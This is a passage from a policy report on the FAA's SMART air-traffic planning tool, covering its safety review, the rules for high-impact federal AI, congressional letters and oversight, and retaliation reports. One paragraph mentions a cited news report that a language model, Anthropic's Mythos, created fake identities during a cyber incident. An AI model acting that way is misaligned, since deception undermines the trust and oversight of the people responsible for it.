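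NATCA's numbers for November 2026 imply about 11,000 fully qualified controllers. The union told Congress in 2015 that the controller shortage had reached a crisis and that the FAA had missed its hiring targets for five years in a row. Hiring and training a controller can take two to six years, so even a successful recruitment drive in 2026 would do little to ease the shortage in time for the next summer's storms.

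The size of the shortage also depends on the target. In May 2026, the FAA published a workforce plan with a much lower target for qualified controllers, according to Flying's *ATCs Left Out of FAA Staffing Model Change, Union Says*. NATCA said the agency had excluded it from that work too and that the new staffing model rested on faulty research. A lower target reduces the calculated shortage but doesn't change the number of controllers or the amount of traffic they handle.

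After Duffy's remarks in April, many people feared that the software would replace controllers. ASI and Thales said that it would not take over controllers' second-by-second decisions and would make their jobs easier, according to E&E News' *How the FAA wants to use artificial intelligence*. These statements are believable because SMART does a different job from controllers. Even with a perfect plan, the Miami flight would still need a controller in every sector along its route. Hurt reports that some unions are still wary and say the wider modernization should not reduce human jobs.

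SMART could make work easier for some controllers than for others. FAA administrator Bryan Bedford said in June that FMDS and SMART together would ease controllers' workload, according to the Department of Transportation. That should be true for the Jacksonville controllers if ten flights reach their sector instead of 14, but less so for their neighbors, who get two extra flights. A reroute before takeoff needs no additional radio calls, but when a flight is rerouted in the air, a controller has to read out the new route and listen to the pilot repeat it.

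So far the effect must be tiny in either direction, since 200 reroutes across 22 centers is about nine per center in roughly two months. Traffic managers are more likely to have noticed a difference, probably extra work, because they now judge the tool's recommendations while still using the older planning tools.

SMART also uses controller staffing data, so it can recommend sending flights around a sector when a controller there calls in sick. This protects the controllers on duty from too much traffic, and it could help supervisors see hours ahead where they will need someone to work overtime.

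The same feature could make the shortage harder to see. If planners steer traffic around short-staffed sectors early enough, flights will take slightly longer routes and neighboring sectors will be busier, but the FAA will record fewer delays as caused by staffing. The case for filling the vacancies will then look weaker than it is.

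## Safety review and oversight: what Congress asked and what the rules require

Two sets of rules could apply to SMART. The FAA has its own process for finding hazards before it changes the air traffic system, and the White House requires federal agencies to test and assess risky uses of AI. The FAA may have followed both, but it hasn't published the documents that would show whether it did. House Democrats asked for them in October 2026 and said in late November that they had received nothing of substance.

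### How the FAA assesses a change

The Air Traffic Organization, the branch of the FAA that runs air traffic control, has a Safety Management System, a set of procedures for finding and reducing risks. The most relevant part is safety risk management, which staff must consider whenever they plan a change that could affect the safety of air traffic services, such as new equipment, software or procedures.

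A panel, which normally includes people who will use the new system, describes the change and lists the hazards it might create. The panel works out what could cause each hazard, rates the risk and decides how to reduce it. The rating combines the severity of the worst credible outcome with its likelihood. If the panel rates a risk as high, the FAA has to reduce it before going ahead. A manager can sign to accept lower risks, and staff then monitor what happens.

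In the Jacksonville example, one hazard is that SMART sends flights into a neighboring sector that is already full. The cause might be a poor storm forecast or a weather feed that has stopped updating. The worst credible outcome might be that an overloaded controller lets two aircraft get too close. The panel would consider existing protections, such as the managers' right to refuse a recommendation and the controllers' own conflict warnings. It might add another, such as a limit on how many flights planners can move into one sector at a time.

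The likelihood of an overloaded sector depends on how heavily planners use SMART. The FAA hasn't said whether any of the first 180 reroutes overloaded a sector. Even if none did, the sample is so small that the true rate could plausibly be as high as one in 60. At the early pace of 3.6 reroutes a day, that rate would mean one overload about every 17 days, but at 200 reroutes a day it would mean more than three a day. Before expanding SMART nationally, the FAA would therefore have needed to revisit any assessment it made for Washington, even if the software stayed the same.

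A panel that finds no hazards still has to write down why, so the FAA should have a document that either lists SMART's hazards or explains why there are none, unless it decided that the process didn't apply to SMART. The agency could argue that SMART creates no new hazard because it only gives advice and the controllers' equipment works without it. Whichever of these is the case, the FAA could tell Congress in a short letter.

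A signed document wouldn't prove that SMART is safe. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents, found 15,214 cases in the FAA's data of airplanes and helicopters coming close to each other near Reagan National between October 2021 and December 2024. The FAA did not act on this data before the collision of January 2025. According to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell, Duckworth, Warner, Markey, Shaheen & Klobuchar Reintroduce Legislation* (2026), six Democratic senators have proposed a law to review and strengthen the FAA's Safety Management System itself.

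### The In-Service Decision

An In-Service Decision is the FAA's formal approval to deploy a new system for operational use. It comes from the agency's purchasing rules, not its Safety Management System, though it draws on that system's safety work. Officials first go through a checklist that includes test results, safety, security, training and maintenance.

The FAA normally tries a new system at one or two sites and makes this decision before sending it to the rest. For example, ERAM, the system that en route controllers use, had serious software problems at its first sites, Salt Lake City and Seattle, and the FAA finished installing it more than four years late. The delay was expensive, but most of the country kept using the old system while engineers fixed the new one.

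If the FAA treated Washington as a first site, it may not have needed an In-Service Decision before 21 September. The 10 November announcement is harder to reconcile with the usual process because it covered every remaining center. The FAA might still regard SMART as a prototype or an upgrade to an existing system, and either could allow a simpler approval.

In their October letter, published by Ocasio-Cortez's office, the lawmakers ask which official made the decision, when and on what basis. They also ask whether the Air Traffic Organization chose the launch date or Transportation Department leaders directed or approved it, and whether anyone waived or shortened a normal review step to meet it. These are good questions because the launch came only 13 weeks after the contract award, and Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy and FAA administrator Bryan Bedford had publicly promoted the tool.

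### The White House rules on federal AI

The White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued memorandum M-25-21 in April 2025. It gives agencies a good deal of freedom to adopt AI but sets stricter rules for "high-impact" uses, in which the AI's output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. The memorandum also lists purposes that it presumes to be high-impact. The October letter quotes the list as including "traffic control systems and other systems controlling physical transit".

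An agency has to test a high-impact system before using it, in conditions like those it will face. For SMART, this could mean running it on data from past storms and checking its forecasts against what happened. Testers could then repeat this with some of the data missing or an hour old. ASI may not want to share its models, but the FAA could still test the software by giving it data and examining the recommendations.

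The agency also has to write an impact assessment covering the system's purpose, its expected benefit, the data quality, the possible harms and the plan for reassessing them. Someone who did not help develop the system has to review the assessment, and an official has to accept the remaining risk. The reviewer can work for the same agency, so the review is less independent than an audit by the Government Accountability Office (GAO).

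Operators need enough training to interpret the output and recognize its limits. The rules also require monitoring after launch, human oversight and feedback from users. If a high-impact system doesn't meet the requirements, the agency must stop using it. Agencies had a year to comply, and the deadline passed more than five months before SMART went into use.

An agency's chief AI officer can waive a requirement for a particular system only by finding in writing that meeting it would increase overall risk or unacceptably impede critical operations. The agency must report the waiver to OMB and publish a summary. The FAA would find it hard to justify a waiver for SMART on either ground. It had managed traffic without the tool until September, so a few more weeks of testing would not have stopped any critical work.

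The memorandum's exemption for pilot programs would have been more useful to the FAA. It covers trials of limited size and duration that the chief AI officer has certified and tracks. The work around Washington could have qualified, since it involved three airports, a few reroutes a day and a planned 90-day evaluation. But a tool available at all 22 en route centers is hard to describe as a limited pilot, even if planners still rarely use it.

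### Is a planning tool high-impact?

The main argument against classifying SMART as high-impact is that it doesn't control anything. The phrase "other systems controlling physical transit" implies that the traffic control systems on the list direct movement, as railway signals do. SMART suggests routes, which three groups of FAA staff can reject, and controllers keep aircraft apart whichever routes they fly. Weather forecasts also influence where aircraft fly, but few people would call them traffic control systems.

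The counterargument is that advice can be the principal basis for a decision. On 4 November, facilities in the Atlanta area accepted 50 of SMART's 58 recommendations. If nobody would have proposed those 50 routes otherwise, SMART's output was the main reason the flights took them. Human review doesn't settle whether SMART is high-impact, because under the memorandum a use can qualify with or without human oversight.

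The harder part of the definition is whether the reroutes significantly affect safety. An average of 3.6 a day across the country probably doesn't, but 200 on a stormy day might. The FAA plans to use the tool much more, and its classification should depend on that planned use.

Officials have also promised benefits related to safety. Duffy said that SMART would reduce stress on controllers, and the FAA expects it to ease their workload. If the agency claims that good advice makes controllers' work safer by keeping sectors within their limits, it can't easily treat the risk of bad advice overloading sectors as insignificant.

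The case for calling SMART high-impact is somewhat stronger than the case against. "Traffic control systems" is broad enough to cover air traffic planning, and a use on the list counts as high-impact unless the agency determines otherwise in writing. The label's consequences are also modest. The FAA would have to test the software, assess its effects, train its staff and monitor the results, which it should do for a tool like this anyway.

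Agencies use annual AI inventories to report which of their uses are high-impact, but the department's 2025 inventory came too early to settle SMART's status, because the FAA didn't choose the tool's maker until June 2026. The October letter asks for the classification, along with the supporting documents or the written determination that SMART isn't high-impact. Neither Duffy nor the FAA gave a classification in the public replies that reporters quoted.

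### The letter of 9 October: pause the tool

Opposition in Congress began on the day of the launch, when Representative Don Beyer, a Virginia Democrat, called on the FAA to suspend SMART immediately. After Bedford spoke to him, Beyer described "a good conversation" that had eased some of his worries, Graham (2026) reported on 2 October in *Transportation works to ease fears about new AI air traffic control tool*.

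A week later, Beyer and five other Democrats led a letter asking Duffy and Bedford to pause the tool (Representative Ocasio-Cortez, *Ocasio-Cortez, McClain Delaney, Beyer, Mfume, Subramanyam, and Elfreth Lead Calls to Pause*, 2026). All except Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, of New York, represent districts in Maryland or Virginia, so many of their constituents use the three Washington airports or live under their flight paths. More than two dozen lawmakers signed the letter, according to Shepardson's *Lawmakers ask FAA to pause use of new AI tool* (2026).

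The lawmakers gave the officials until 19 October to reply. Besides asking about the formal approvals, they asked which AI models SMART uses and how accurate they are, including in severe weather and when data is poor or a system is down. They asked whether the FAA had consulted the airlines, the controllers' union, the Metropolitan Washington Airports Authority and the Maryland Aviation Administration. They also asked what training staff had received and whether the FAA had met its obligations to consult its unions.

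The lawmakers also asked about evidence the FAA could collect during the trial. They asked how the agency records whether staff accept or override each recommendation, and whether the entries go into the National Traffic Management Log, its running record of traffic restrictions. Without a record of these decisions, nobody could later learn which rejected recommendations were good or which accepted ones were bad.

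The letter's example of unpredictable AI behavior is less convincing. The lawmakers cited a news report that Anthropic's Mythos, a language model, had created fake identities during a cyber incident. Nothing the FAA has published suggests that SMART is an AI agent of that kind, and a program that forecasts sector traffic fails in different ways. SMART could still have ordinary security weaknesses, since it runs in the cloud and takes in data from many places.

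Ocasio-Cortez said that air traffic control "leaves zero margin for error". This is close to true of keeping aircraft apart, but a planning tool could never meet that standard because planners work with storm forecasts that are often wrong. In *House Democrats push FAA to pause AI tool deployed in DC airspace*, Wilkinson (2026) quotes Beyer's more practical demand that the FAA show the tool is safe and reliable through "air traffic controller feedback and independently verified testing" and publish its findings.

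A 60-day pause would have had little effect on air traffic. At the early pace, it would have meant about 216 fewer reroutes and 36 more hours of flying, spread over millions of flights. At that scale, the tool also could not have done much harm in those 60 days. The better argument for a pause was that it would have given the FAA time to complete and publish its review before staff across the country began to rely on SMART.

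The FAA did not pause. It extended SMART to the Southeast in October and nationwide 32 days after the date of the letter.

### The letter of 13 October: an audit request

Four days after asking for the pause, House Democrats sent a request to Orice Brown, the acting head of the GAO. Twenty-three Democrats, most of those on the House Transportation and Infrastructure Committee, signed it.

According to Wilkinson, they asked the GAO to investigate the safety risk management work the FAA had done for SMART and related platforms, identify the measurable standards the FAA uses to judge performance, and assess how the agency developed and deployed the tool. "Related platforms" could include FMDS, the larger system in the same contract.

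Johnsson reported that the lawmakers worried SMART might "interfere with decision-making by experienced air traffic controllers". SMART advises traffic managers, so it could affect controllers' decisions only indirectly.

The GAO can examine agency records that outsiders never see. An auditor could read the safety documents, compare SMART's forecasts with actual traffic and ask specialists why they rejected particular recommendations. But the GAO can't order the FAA to stop using a tool, and its reviews often take a year or more. By the time it reported, SMART might have been in national use for two summers, and ASI might have changed the software many times.

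It isn't clear whether the GAO has accepted the request. When Ryan covered the Democrats' next letter six weeks later, he still said only that they had requested the audit. The GAO gives high priority to requests from committee leaders of either party, so it will probably agree, but it could start late depending on its staff and other work.

### The letter of 24 November: proof of validation

By the time the Democrats wrote again, SMART was available at all 22 centers, and the ground stop of 13 November had disrupted the travel of an estimated 1.5 million passengers. Representative Rick Larsen, the senior Democrat on the transportation committee, led 24 House Democrats in a letter that criticized the "sudden expansion of a largely untested system". Targeted News Service lists Ocasio-Cortez, a leader of the October letter, among those who announced the new letter.

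The Jerusalem Post published Reuters' account as *US lawmakers raise alarm at national use of FAA AI aviation tool*. Thirty-six days after the first deadline, the lawmakers wrote that they had "yet to receive any substantive information" showing that the FAA had properly validated SMART before expanding it. They asked what data the agency had used for validation and what backups would keep air traffic control reliable if SMART had problems or went down, and they requested an answer by 30 November.

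The FAA hasn't published any test results, which is a fairer complaint than calling SMART "largely untested." That description may go too far, given the airlines' years of using Flyways and the FAA's first seven weeks with SMART. The 180 reroutes and their average savings don't resolve the lawmakers' question, because a tool can save time on most flights and still fail badly in unusual weather.

The lawmakers also cited the ground stop, which they said had shaken the public's faith in the aviation system. L3Harris traced that failure to routers, so it isn't evidence against SMART, but it does make the question about backups more reasonable. The network had two lines, and the flood of messages sometimes affected both. The FAA would therefore need to show that SMART has a backup, that the same fault can't disable both, and that planners still practice working without either.

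### What the FAA and Duffy have replied

Officials have mostly replied by describing what SMART does. "It's always going to be a human that manages the airspace in America," Duffy said at the launch, and the tool would give people better information for that job. The Jerusalem Post reports that he has also called SMART essentially "dumb AI" and said controllers, not the software, remain in charge.

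According to *Lawmakers Seek Pause on FAA AI Tool* (Ryan, 2026), the Transportation Department gave much the same answer, that SMART makes recommendations and FAA staff make the decisions.

Under M-25-21, the safety review depends on how an agency uses an AI tool's output, so calling SMART "dumb AI" has no bearing on it. A simple program with bad data can overload a sector as easily as a sophisticated one. The label does fairly distinguish SMART from a chatbot or an AI agent that acts by itself.

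The FAA declined to comment to Reuters on the November letter and said it would respond directly to the lawmakers. No reply had become public by early December, though the agency may have answered some of the questions below in a private reply.

| Question | Public answer | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Can staff refuse a recommendation? | Yes, FAA staff decide | Answered |
| When will SMART expand? | The FAA extended it to all 22 centers on 10 November | Answered |
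| How does it connect to controllers' systems? | It doesn't feed them, but the FAA hasn't published its data links | Partly answered |
| Whom did the FAA consult? | The airlines met the FAA almost weekly, while the controllers' union says it had no role | Partly answered |
| What happens if SMART fails? | Controllers' screens keep working, but there is no published plan for traffic managers | Partly answered |
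| Can staff override advice that their managers have accepted, and does the FAA record it? | None | Unanswered |
| Was there an In-Service Decision or a signed safety document? | None | Unanswered |
| Is SMART high-impact AI? | None | Unanswered |
| Which models does it use, and what data validated them? | None beyond the average savings | Unanswered |
| What training did staff receive? | None | Unanswered |
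| What results would justify expansion? | None | Unanswered |
| Who oversees the tool? | None | Unanswered |

The answer about consultation comes from the airlines and the union rather than from the FAA.

The unanswered questions are mostly about how the FAA checked SMART. The agency could easily answer some of them. For example, it could say whether and when it made an In-Service Decision without revealing anything sensitive about the software. It may have better reasons to withhold other material, since ASI's methods are commercially valuable and a detailed account of weaknesses could help an attacker. But lawmakers and the GAO can read such documents in confidence.

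The airlines' trade group and Delta's chief executive have also publicly backed the tool. Their support carries some weight because airlines pay for the fuel and deal with the missed connections when a reroute goes wrong. But they are judging whether SMART helps their operations, and an airline can't tell from its own flights whether a sector elsewhere became too full.

SMART may not need the years of testing that a collision avoidance system does. That justifies a shorter review, but the FAA still has to show that it carried one out.

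### The reports of retaliation

The most serious and least documented allegation in the November letter concerns retaliation. According to The Jerusalem Post, the lawmakers cited reports that the FAA may have retaliated against staff who objected, on safety grounds, to the speed of SMART's deployment. Ryan also describes "possible retaliation". Neither article names an employee or says what the agency allegedly did, and the FAA declined to comment.

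An earlier allegation involves a different tool, Time-Based Flow Management, which helps controllers put aircraft in order and assign them times. At a hearing in May 2026, a senator told Bedford about a whistleblower at the Potomac TRACON, which handles traffic near the Washington airports. The whistleblower had said that FAA leaders told controllers to use the tool at all times, even when controllers thought bad weather or complex traffic made it unsafe. According to the transcript published by the Senate Commerce Committee (2026), the senator also said that a person who objected was removed from their duties and faced retaliation.

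This happened before SMART went into use, and the account comes from one whistleblower through a senator's office, so it can't confirm the later reports. If the account is accurate, a formal right to use professional judgment may not protect someone who exercises it.

Retaliation would also weaken the evidence about SMART's safety, because the FAA depends on its staff to report hazards. If SMART has made four dangerous recommendations and staff would normally report each with a probability of one half, the chance that nobody reports any of them is about 6%. If fear of punishment halves the probability of a report, that chance rises to 32%. A trial with no reports would then be much weaker evidence that nothing had gone wrong.

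Federal employees can file retaliation complaints with the Office of Special Counsel, an independent agency that investigates them. An investigator would need to establish what the employee reported, when managers learned of it and whether they treated that person differently afterward. The dates matter because the FAA might have reassigned someone for an unrelated reason.

### What Congress can do next

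Democrats, then the minority in the House, wrote all three letters. Minority members can ask questions and request audits, but the majority runs the committees, schedules hearings and can issue subpoenas for documents. The FAA faced no legal penalty for missing the lawmakers' October deadline.

Bedford had testified about SMART at a House hearing before the launch. On the evening of 9 November, the day before the FAA announced the national expansion, Giaritelli (2026) reported in *Air traffic controllers dealt another blow as Bedford escapes oversight* that another House hearing with him had been postponed. Bedford appeared before a House subcommittee on 1 December, the day after the deadline in the third letter, and explained the causes of the ground stop.

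Johnsson wrote in October that SMART would face more scrutiny if Democrats won the House in the November elections. The vote on 3 November didn't immediately change the committees, because the new Congress doesn't meet until January 2027. Whoever leads the transportation committee then could start by requesting the signed safety document, the In-Service Decision and the high-impact determination. If the FAA completed them before the launch, it could hand them over within days.
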